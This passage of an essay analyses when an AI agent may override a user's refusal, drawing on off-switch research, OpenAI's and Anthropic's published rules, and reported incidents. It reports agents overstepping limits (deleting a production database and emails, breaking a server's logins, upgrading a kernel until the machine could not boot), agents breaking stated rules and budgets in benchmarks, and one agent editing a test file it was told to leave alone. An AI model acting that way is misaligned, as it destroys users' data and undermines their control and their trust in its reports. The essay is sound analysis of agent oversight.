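The bulletin may also be fake. Suppose a fake would lead the agent to install malware and cost the user the same $20,000. Even with the original 5%, installing would then be better only if the chance of a fake were below about 1.2%.

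Now suppose the user is out of contact until Friday, so the agent cannot ask. The expected loss is $400 from waiting and $900 from installing, so the agent should leave the machine alone. But if the chance of an attack were 10% instead of 2%, the expected loss from waiting would be $2,000, and installing would look better despite the user's refusal.

Raising the chance of an attack from 4% to 5% is enough to change whether the agent should obey the user or override them. The agent would be guessing at that chance, because a bulletin that attackers are using a flaw doesn't show how likely they are to reach a particular laptop. The user may also have given the instruction because they were about to be out of contact. Someone who says "not until Friday" before boarding a ship probably wants the instruction to hold while they are away.

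### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that, under fairly general conditions, a robot does better to ask a person than to guess what they want. The robot in the paper's model is designed to benefit a person but doesn't know exactly what the person values. It is considering an action worth U to the person, where U is negative if the action would do harm. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

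Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible, and switching off is worth 0. Without the person's help, the robot can do no better than the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0).

A rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is worth max(U, 0) in each case, and E[max(U, 0)] on average. In every case max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average cannot be smaller than either of theirs:

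E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring to a rational person is never worse for the robot than deciding for itself. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is almost sure the action is good.

In the Friday example, a harmless update is worth $400 to the user because it removes the risk of an attack. An update that breaks needed software is worth −$2,600. If the chance of a breaking update is 5%, installing at once is worth $250 on average and deferring is worth $380. If the chance is 30%, installing at once is worth −$500, which is worse than doing nothing ($0), and deferring is worth $280. These are the savings in the table above.

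People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. They modelled an adult who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

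Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as U rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. So the robot has more reason to defer when it is unsure, and less when it is confident and the person's decisions depend little on what is good for them.

A simpler version assumes that the Friday user answers wrongly a fixed share of the time, whatever is at stake. With a 5% chance of trouble, asking is better than installing without asking unless the user is wrong more than about 25% of the time. With a 30% chance, asking is best unless the user is wrong more than about 26% of the time, in which case it is better to leave the machine alone. A user's poor judgement is therefore not always a reason to override them. Most of the students in Wash and colleagues' study misunderstood something about updates, but nobody had explained the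 flaw to them first, so their mistakes are a poor guide to how often an informed user would answer wrongly.

The game more clearly supports asking the user than following Tuesday's instruction. The person in the game decides after hearing the proposal, whereas the user refused on Tuesday, before the bulletin came out. The game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the second assumption. In its example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

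| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (harmless failure) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission but cannot tell the user which code it has, the user's best policy is to let it run the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant waits only with the 2.0 code and runs the 1.0 code without asking, since the 1.0 code can at worst fail harmlessly. So always waiting is not the best policy, even with a perfectly rational user.

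But acting alone brings a gain only because the assistant can't explain what it knows. If it can tell the user which code it has, the user allows only the two matching combinations, which is worth 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. They also found that letting the two exchange only limited messages can make the best assistant defer less often. An agent that asks "Install update?" should therefore also tell the user what the flaw allows, what a restart would stop and where the bulletin came from.

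### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

People sometimes give orders that do not serve their own aims. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that uses past orders to estimate what the person values and then does whatever best fits that estimate. The study measured the second robot's "autonomy advantage", the extra benefit it produces over the obedient robot.

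If a robot's model of a person is right and the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that best infers what the person wants does better than one that follows every order. Suppose a user has postponed updates twenty times while working and always let them run when the computer was idle. One evening, with nothing running, the user clicks "postpone" out of habit. An agent that has learned the pattern can tell that this was probably a slip. The more mistakes people make, the more the robot can eventually gain by not following every order, but the longer it takes to learn what they value.

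The result can reverse when the model is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated people whose preferences depended on ten features of each action, then hid some of those features from the robot. It disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had followed every order. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot became more obedient and still gained an advantage in the long run.

The Friday agent's model could easily be missing a feature. For example, the update might change how a mathematical library rounds numbers, so that new results no longer match the user's earlier runs, and repeating those runs would cost $5,000. An agent that counts only attacks and broken software would expect installing to save the user $250, when it would actually cost them $4,750. The user's refusal would look irrational to the agent because its model omits the cost of repeating the runs.

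Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to notice that its model of a person's preferences is missing something. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether it would have followed each order if it had been the first. Under a reasonable model, some set of preferences can nearly always explain a single order. If the robot's model often cannot explain one, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. By the same reasoning, an agent that cannot explain a user's refusal should first doubt its model of the user.

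*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, was more worried. He showed that mistakes in a robot's model of what people value can remove its reason to follow even a shutdown command. He wanted shutdown to depend on something simpler, such as a small module that engineers have verified. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this as a dispute over whether such disobedience is a feature or a bug.

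Carey's concern matters more in the Friday example. The benefits of inferring preferences build up over many mostly minor decisions, but this agent has one instruction to learn from and could destroy a week's work. A user can also apply Carey's remedy to updates by giving the agent an account without permission to install them. The user's refusal then holds even if the agent reasons incorrectly.

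### What the agent can do instead

An agent can protect its user without overriding a refusal. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that automated systems never override people's commands and always leave room for dialogue. The Friday agent has four options, listed from best to worst.

1. Ask again, with the new fact.
2. Take a reversible step the user has already permitted.
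3. Warn the user and carry on.
4. Decline to continue.

The agent should first ask again, because only that can turn Tuesday's refusal into an informed decision. It should send one message explaining that attackers are using a flaw in this version, that the fix needs a restart, and that the restart would end the simulation. The message should link to the maker's own site so that the user can check the bulletin. If the bulletin is fake, asking will have taken a minute of the user's time, whereas acting on it could have compromised the machine. If the user still says no, the agent should leave the update alone and not ask again until something else changes. It also shouldn't ask about every fix, because the requests would soon become as tiresome as the notifications on Oakley's Mac.

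While the agent waits, or if it can't reach the user, it can lower the risk with a reversible step. Suppose the user has already allowed the agent to change firewall settings, and blocking incoming connections would cut the chance of an attack from 2% to 0.5%. The expected loss from leaving the update until Friday would then fall from $400 to $100. That is less than the $150 expected loss from installing it now, even if the user's refusal is no evidence that they have a reason to wait. The agent could also copy the simulation's results to a backup drive.

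The agent has to check that a step that seems easy to undo is also harmless. Turning off the Wi-Fi, for example, could disrupt the simulation if it needs a licence server or data from another computer. An agent that runs on its developer's servers would also lose its connection to the computer and be unable to turn the Wi-Fi back on. The permission also has to come from the user. If the agent could authorize anything it judged reversible, it could install the update on the grounds that it can be rolled back, even though a rollback would not restore the simulation.

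A warning alone informs the user without asking for a decision. It suits a user who has said they don't want to discuss updates, and it is worth leaving for someone who won't see it until Friday. It ranks below a firewall change because it doesn't reduce the risk in the meantime.

Declining to continue does the least good here. If the agent's job is to watch the simulation, stopping leaves the flaw in place and the simulation unwatched. Stopping makes more sense when the agent's own work adds to the danger, for instance if the flaw is in the browser and the task involves opening unfamiliar websites. The agent could then stop browsing, tell the user why, and leave the simulation running.

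## What AI developers tell their systems to do when a user says no

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published the rules they train their models to follow. Under both, the Friday agent should tell the user about the flaw and then accept the user's answer. OpenAI sets a fixed limit on what the agent may do, while Anthropic relies mostly on the model's judgement. Both let the company that deploys the agent outrank the user in many cases.

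### OpenAI's fixed limit

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) requires that the user and the model both understand the scope of the model's autonomy. This scope determines which parts of a task the model may take on, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. The user can agree to the scope in conversation, or the product can set it, for example through a coding assistant's option to apply changes automatically.

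The agent must then stay within the scope unless the user or developer widens it. OpenAI adds that "no exceptions apply", even when an action outside the scope seems to be in the user's best interest. An agent that thinks a wider scope would give a much better result has to explain why and wait for approval. Under this rule, the Friday agent can't install the update without approval, however likely it thinks an attack is.

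OpenAI wants the model to push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests, "while remaining respectful of the user's final decisions". For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own.

OpenAI's rule also requires every scope to have a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one. An owner who was in hospital when the limit passed would come home to a machine that the agent had left alone. When a Windows pause runs out, by contrast, the owner's refusal lapses and updates resume.

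OpenAI wants the platform to record the scope, including the permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost. Such a record could keep a refusal from being lost. ChatGPT cuts very long conversations down to the newest and most relevant parts, so an instruction that exists only in the chat could be dropped within a day, and the user may not know which parts the model still has.

### The October 2026 revision

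On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need to do more than interpret their instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

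Asking a model to look beyond its instructions could encourage it to second-guess the user. OpenAI warns, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

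This rules out the most tempting excuse for installing the Friday update, which is that the user would agree after reading the bulletin. The agent may be 95% sure of that, and it may be right, but the user hasn't agreed. The preference-inferring robot in Milli and colleagues' study would install the update based on that prediction.

Mowshowitz also notes a new instruction not to get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. The Friday agent therefore may not ask a second agent to install the update, or set a timer that installs it on Thursday night.

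Another change lets users override the rule that an agent should minimise side effects and prefer steps that are easy to reverse. In the 2025 version, nobody could override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although when he consulted Anthropic's Claude Opus, its answer was that the change made no practical difference. Users who waive the rule give up only their own protection. But under the 2025 version, developers could also override any rule that users could, so they may now be able to waive this protection for other people.

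### Anthropic's reliance on judgement

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. It says Claude should respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. Claude should also consider the user's long-term wellbeing, without being paternalistic.

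Another of their examples is closer to the Friday update. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. A security flaw discovered while watching a simulation is similar to those other bugs.

The constitution also covers legal activities that endanger only the user. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the person's welfare against their autonomy, and generally to err on the side of autonomy. This is close to Feinberg's rejection of hard paternalism, although "generally" allows exceptions. The passage is about people who ask Claude to help them take a risk, while the Friday user only wants to be left alone until the simulation finishes. It would be odd for Claude to help one person take a risk but forcibly stop another from taking a smaller one.

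Anthropic tells Claude to avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited, or would prohibit if asked. Claude may decline a task, but it shouldn't do something else instead unless someone asks it to.

Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement than OpenAI does, which is probably a mistake here by Anthropic's own criteria. Askell and colleagues accept that firm rules are better when errors are severe, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model, as they could here with fake security bulletins.

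A badly drawn fixed limit can also cause problems. An agent with a strict scope, watching the simulation on a laptop, might see the battery running low but have no permission to dim the screen, so it would have to send a message and wait for a reply that might not come. Claude, using its judgement, would probably handle this correctly.

### The Friday update under both sets of rules

| Situation | OpenAI's Spec | Claude's constitution |
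|---|---|---|
| The user can reply | Explain the flaw and ask | Voice the concern and ask |
| The user says no again | Accept it | Accept it |
| The user is out of contact | Leave the update alone | Almost certainly leave it alone, because the user has prohibited it |
| The bulletin tells agents to install a fix | Ignore the instruction, because a web page has no authority | Treat the instruction as information |
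| The agent's deployer requires updates | The deployer outranks the user | The deployer usually outranks the user, within limits |

OpenAI gives an example similar to the fake bulletin. A user asks the model to follow the security procedures on a company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added instructions there to switch off two-factor authentication, the second check at login. The model should question those instructions and ask the user to confirm them, even though the user told it to follow the page. The Friday user hasn't told the agent to follow any bulletin, so the agent has even less reason to obey one.

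The best argument for forced updates is that an unpatched computer can endanger other people, and neither document addresses that case. OpenAI forbids its model to pursue goals of its own, such as enforcing laws or morality, so a spreading worm would not expand what the agent is allowed to do. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to the interests of people outside the conversation. That might justify a stronger warning, or refusing to do work that spreads the danger, but hardly installing an update the user has prohibited. Both companies therefore give their agents less freedom than Microsoft gave its updater in 2015.

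If the pause on Windows updates runs out on Thursday, Windows may restart and end the simulation even though the agent, by doing nothing, has obeyed the user's order not to update or restart. OpenAI tells its model to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, so the agent should warn the user and offer to renew the pause. It would need permission to change that setting itself.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a 37-page draft meant to guide the development of Microsoft's own models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) describes the code's central idea as AI that stays firmly under human control and does not act on its own. An agent that installed an update the user had refused would be hard to reconcile with that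 idea, but Windows would still install the update once the pause had expired.

### Who outranks the user

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gives them. Its fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's messages to the model, the developer's instructions and then the user's. The developer is whoever builds a product on OpenAI's model, and may be the user's employer. If the developer has written "install critical security updates immediately", that instruction overrides the user's "not until Friday".

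On an employer's laptop this is reasonable, because the employer owns the machine. On a personal computer, the developer of an AI assistant would have the same power over its users that Microsoft had over home users of Windows 10. OpenAI gives developers wide freedom because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". Windows 10 gives reason to doubt this, since it reached a billion devices even though its updates were mandatory.

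Anthropic lets the companies that deploy Claude restrict what it does for users, but doesn't let them use it against users' interests. That limit would barely help the Friday user, because a company that ordered the update could say the update protected them.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company doesn't want models choosing which instructions to obey. If OpenAI trained them to choose based on its view of what is good for society, it would be deciding what is moral for a very large number of people. This is a good reason to keep models from overriding users, but OpenAI itself still has the power to override them.

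OpenAI uses that power most openly with teenagers. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced extra safety principles for users aged 13 to 17. Mill made an exception for children too, so few people will object to the aim. The harder cases are adults whom OpenAI mistakes for teenagers, though they can restore the ordinary version by proving their age.

### Confirmation prompts

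In products, these rules mostly take the form of a prompt in which the agent describes what it is about to do and waits for the user to approve or refuse. OpenAI's Operator, a computer-use agent released in January 2025, asked for approval before steps such as placing an order or sending an email. Google forbids developers to bypass the confirmations that its computer-use model requests for risky actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it edits a file or runs most commands, and the user can approve once or allow similar commands from then on.

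When a user refuses a command in Claude Code, the program around the model blocks it, however good a reason the model thinks it has for running it. Carey wanted a similar safeguard for shutdown commands.

The safeguard still depends on the user reading the prompt. OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything, and research on older kinds of prompt supports this. In an experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, published in 2010, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found that people accepted a consent request more readily the more it looked like an ordinary licence agreement. In 2015 Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process images fell sharply the second time a warning appeared, and changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline.

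People heed some warnings, though. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined about 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Users clicked past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and fake websites, but about 70% of Chrome's warnings that a site had failed an identity check. The identity warnings were often false alarms. Users are likely to click past a prompt that usually concerns something harmless, too.

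Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 93% of its prompts. The rate could be high because users have stopped reading the prompts, or because most of the commands deserve approval. A better measure of whether users are reading would be how often they approve a command in a test that they plainly should refuse.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and the user should refuse one of the requests. A user who reads one request in ten will let the bad action through 90% of the time. If the agent asks only about the four most serious actions, and the user reads eight requests in ten, the figure falls to 20%. If whatever picks the four leaves out the bad action half the time, the figure is 60%, which is still better than asking about everything.

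Developers can also reduce the number of permission prompts by restricting what the agent can reach. In Anthropic's own use, confining Claude Code to certain files and network addresses removed 84% of them. The Friday agent's user is much more likely to read the message about the security flaw if it is the first message of the day.

### When OpenAI switched the model

OpenAI points out that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product. Other parts of the product can therefore override a user even when the model follows its rules. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model from the one the user had picked.

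OpenAI's reason for switching models was user safety. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. On 2 September it announced that when its system detected signs such as acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a model that reasons for longer before answering, whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI said these models applied its safety guidelines more consistently.

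Users noticed in late September, and many were angry. Some had chosen an older model, GPT-4o, because they found it warmer. OpenAI had withdrawn it in August and restored it to paying customers after complaints, so these users felt the company was taking it away again. They objected that the switch happened without a visible notice, that harmless emotional messages triggered it, and that adults couldn't turn it off.

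Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary, that the system decided message by message whether to switch, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. In early October OpenAI made its faster standard model better at recognising distress and began sending these messages to it. Later that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company's mental-health restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to many people who had no such problems, and promised to relax them. OpenAI kept the routing, and in February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

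The evidence that the switch helps users is about the quality of the answers. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that clinicians had compared its updated model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found that the updated model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers. That is a good reason to prefer the updated model in those conversations. But OpenAI did not publish a comparison of how people fared with and without the switch, or a count of how often the system switched someone who was in no danger.

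False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its users in a given week show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, which is 1,500 people in every million. If the system detected 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would switch 1,350 people who were in danger and 9,985 who were not, so about 88% of the switches would be mistakes. OpenAI also meant the system to catch other kinds of distress, so the real share of mistakes may be lower.

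### How the switch differs from a forced update

A mistaken switch usually does little damage, whereas a mistaken update can leave a computer unable to start. After a switch, the user gets a reply in a different tone, and the next message can go back to the chosen model. The ownership argument is also weaker here, because the model runs on OpenAI's machines and the user's computer stays as it was.

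If overrides are allowed only to prevent injury, the switch is easier to justify than almost any security update, because the possible harm is death. Soft paternalism also gives it some support, since Mill's exceptions included people too agitated to think properly, and someone in acute distress may be in that state. The user had also refused less firmly than Oakley did when he switched off updates on his Mac. Choosing GPT-4o from a menu expresses a preference, but it isn't a request never to be switched, at least until the user complains.

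OpenAI did worst at notifying users. They would think to ask which model was replying only if they already suspected a switch. OpenAI could have added a line to the conversation naming the new model and giving the reason for the change. Google had similarly told Pixel 4a owners too little. The Spec OpenAI published that October commits the company to further transparency when it makes significant changes to its models' behaviour.

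That line could also have offered adults a way back. The best argument against including one is that someone in immediate danger might take it. But the system had misread many more people than that, and they could have corrected the mistake at once. OpenAI would also have learned how often its detector was wrong.

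## What agents have done against users' instructions

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who headed Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, asked an AI agent to find his desktop computer on the network and log in. He had written the agent himself as a short program that let Anthropic's Claude run commands on his laptop. After giving it the task, he walked away and forgot about it, and the agent went on to upgrade the desktop's software until the machine would no longer start.

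Shlegeris came back ten minutes later. In a post quoted in Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot from*, he says the agent had logged in, looked around and begun upgrading "a bunch of stuff", including the kernel. When the desktop did not start using the new kernel, the agent edited the settings that control how the machine starts. Shlegeris was "amused enough to just let it continue", so he shares the blame for the result.

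This is the recorded case closest to a forced update, but Shlegeris had not refused an update. He had expected the agent to find the computer and stop. A reader commenting under Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* quoted the line "you don't need to ask before installing software" from the agent's standing instructions, and noted that the desktop had shown the agent a notice of 227 available updates. If the reader is right, the agent exceeded its task but arguably not its permissions.

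An agent can act against its user's wishes because it has lost an instruction, because it does more than the task requires, or because it knowingly overrides a refusal for the user's good. The first two are defects that hardly anyone would defend. Only the third raises the question that software makers face with forced updates.

### Two changes approved, seven made

A developer who runs a small business from one rented server asked an AI assistant to audit the server's security and performance. The only account of what happened is *My AI Locked Me Out of My Own Server*, by the developer, rentierdigital. The assistant reported seven problems, and the developer approved two changes: switching off a display feature and stopping a program that was using too much memory.

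The assistant took seven steps within thirty seconds, and the developer's list of them includes neither of the approved changes. It barred the main administrator account from logging in, deleted that account's keys and added several new login restrictions. It put one of these in a part of the settings file where it isn't allowed, so the login service failed when the assistant restarted it, and nobody could connect. It took two hours to get back in, which the assistant managed by writing a program that typed the repair command into the hosting company's emergency console one character at a time.

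Most of these changes would have made the server more secure if the assistant had written them correctly, so the case resembles a software maker installing security fixes that an owner has skipped. The developer thinks the assistant treated its own report as a list of tasks, and admits approving two items without saying "only two". Most people would take that approval to mean the rest should wait. But the developer had not forbidden the other changes, and nothing in the account suggests that the assistant noticed a limit and decided to ignore it.

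### The instruction that OpenClaw lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages without asking. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that Yue's repeated commands to stop had no effect, and that she had to shut the agent down at the computer it was running on. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

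Yue had first tried the agent on a test inbox, where it worked as intended. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the agent lost her instruction while working through it, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026). The cause was context compaction, which shortens a long conversation to make room for more. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake".

The model could not have weighed Yue's instruction against her interests, because it no longer had the instruction. Her explanation accounts for the first deletions but not for why her later commands failed. They could have failed because the agent read new messages only after finishing a batch of work, or because it read them and carried on. Keeping a record of the instruction outside the conversation, as OpenAI's Model Spec calls for, might have prevented all the deletions.

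### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete the main database and attached backups of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test copy of the system when a login problem blocked it. It looked for another access key, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, which contained the live data.

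The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS used a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the rest of the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume from Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older method the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added the delay to that method.

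Cursor's rules prohibited the agent from running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked. Git is a program that keeps versions of code and doesn't manage storage volumes, so when the agent deleted one, it violated the rule's purpose but not its wording. Crane says PocketOS had also set its own explicit safety rules.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. This reply is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, though many headlines called it a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model produces such text from patterns in its training and from the conversation so far, and that models tend to tell people what they want to hear. By then the conversation contained the rules, the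 deletion and the owner's angry response, so the agent might have written much the same apology whatever the cause. Logs can confirm which key it used and which command it sent, but not whether it guessed.

What an agent writes before it acts is better evidence, although it may leave things out.

A month earlier, a Claude Code agent had deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, while clearing up duplicates it had created by mistake. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, notes that the owner's precautions afterwards all concerned backups and protection against deletion, and that he changed nothing about the agent.

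### Looking for an override meant to help the user

None of these agents is known to have overridden a user's refusal for the user's own good. Another Cursor case that Crane mentions, from December 2025, comes closest to a plain refusal by a user. The user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in the mode meant to restrain the agent. Nothing in Crane's description suggests that the agent was trying to protect anyone.

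The absence of such a case doesn't show that it never happens. People write about agents that cause damage, but if an agent installed a fix its user had refused and everything kept working, the user might not notice and would have little reason to post about it. Larger counts of incidents don't help much either. Chandler reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system did something covert, deceptive or unrequested. That total mixes very different acts, and nobody knows how many tasks AI systems carried out in that period, so we can't calculate a rate.

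### How often agents break stated limits in tests

Tests can catch what users miss, because the researchers check the machine afterwards. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 openly available models office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. In one, the agent has to make a payment that still lacks one of its two required signatures, but the user has left and the approvers are away. In one version the user states the rule, and in another it appears only in a company document that the task mentions. The researchers ran both versions with and without pressure to finish, in the form of orders to see the job through and up to six automatic messages sending the agent back to work.

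*SEAM* (2026) had computer-use agents make bookings under limits such as "no tour above £250". In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary requests that could lead an agent to do more than it was asked. When asked to tidy a folder, for example, several agents also deleted an old file that held the only copy of a system's passwords. Some versions of each request stated what the agent was allowed to do, and others left the agent to infer it.

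| Limit | Test | Share of runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the user's instruction | Lee and colleagues | 4.7%, or 8.5% under pressure to finish |
| Same rule in a company document | Lee and colleagues | 32.2%, or 43.6% under pressure to finish |
| Budget stated by the user | *SEAM* | 61.0% and 38.5% in two sets of runs |
| Budget shown only on the screen | *SEAM* | 92.6% to 100% |
| Scope spelled out in the request, Claude Code | Qu and colleagues | 0.0% |
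| Scope left for the agent to infer, Claude Code | Qu and colleagues | 17.1% |

Agents keep a limit much more often when the user states it in the request. Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem for test designers, because an agent that matches its actions to a written list isn't showing that it can work out the limits for itself. But a user who wants a refusal to hold is probably safer writing "no updates until Friday" in the instruction than leaving the same words in a file of project notes, as long as the conversation stays short enough for the agent to retain the instruction.

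The budget results are much worse, and the agents often knew they were overspending. In more than 60% of the runs that broke a stated budget, the agent's final message named the limit and reported a booking that exceeded it. *SEAM* suggests that agents treat a budget as negotiable, as many human assistants would if the only tour left cost £260. "Not until Friday" is a flat prohibition, but an agent might treat the date as negotiable too.

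How often agents broke the rule also varied by model. When the rule was in a document and the agent was under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. When the user stated the rule, gpt-oss-120b's rate fell to 15.5%.

### The reasons agents give

In Lee and colleagues' test, agents rarely broke a rule because they had missed it. Under pressure, 98.3% of the violations of documented rules came after the agent had seen the rule. In a sample of violations classified by another model, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it 89% of the time. The agent's most common reason was the user's goal, given in 83% of the sampled violations.

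These agents broke rules to finish what the user had asked for, not to protect the user. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) also studies agents that understand a limit and break it to reach a performance target.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) comes closer to the reasoning that might lead an agent to override a user's refusal. Agents were given programming tasks in which the tests contradicted the written specification. One agent, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, was told not to modify the test file. It reasoned that this was probably a standard instruction for normal cases, "but this is a special case where the test has a bug", and edited the file. An agent watching a simulation could similarly argue that "not until Friday" was meant for an ordinary week and doesn't apply during an attack. Because that might be true,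 the agent should ask the user. In the programming tasks, adding one sentence that stated which goal came first eliminated the cheating.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) comes closest to describing an agent that takes a forbidden step to help the user. The researchers gave agents tasks with explicit limits, such as a budget or a prohibited tool, put them under varying pressure and graded how they justified their actions. The grading scale includes the sample justification "Preventing the user's financial ruin outweighs the policy violation." An agent that reasons this way is breaking a policy to protect the user, and nothing suggests that the user objects.

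Some agents instead defer too much to users. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 that recognised a safety problem with creating a 20,000-gigabyte disk partition, then went ahead because the user had requested it.

These results suggest that the agents in these tests act mainly to complete the task. In the Friday example, the task is to watch the simulation, and installing the update would ruin it, so an agent trying to complete the task has a reason to respect the refusal. The risk is greater when the agent needs the update to finish its task. Suppose an owner refuses a new version of Windows and later asks an agent to set up a program that needs it. The agent seems more likely to install that version to finish the setup than to protect the owner's safety.

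### Orders to keep going

How often an agent exceeds its scope depends largely on the product around the model. In Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's command-line agent ran without stopping for approval and exceeded their scope in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, exceeded its scope in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. The rate for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product.

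Developers sometimes write pressure to keep working into an agent's instructions. Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* describes a Claude Code session in which the agent produced a paragraph of its hidden instructions. According to the paragraph, the user could not answer questions, and the agent should, without asking, take reversible steps that followed from the request. Milco was there to answer. An agent's report of its own instructions may be inaccurate, but the wording is much like that of Shlegeris's homemade agent two years earlier. In Lee and colleagues' test, half of the violations that appeared only under pressure came before the first automatic message, when the agent had received only its opening orders to finish.

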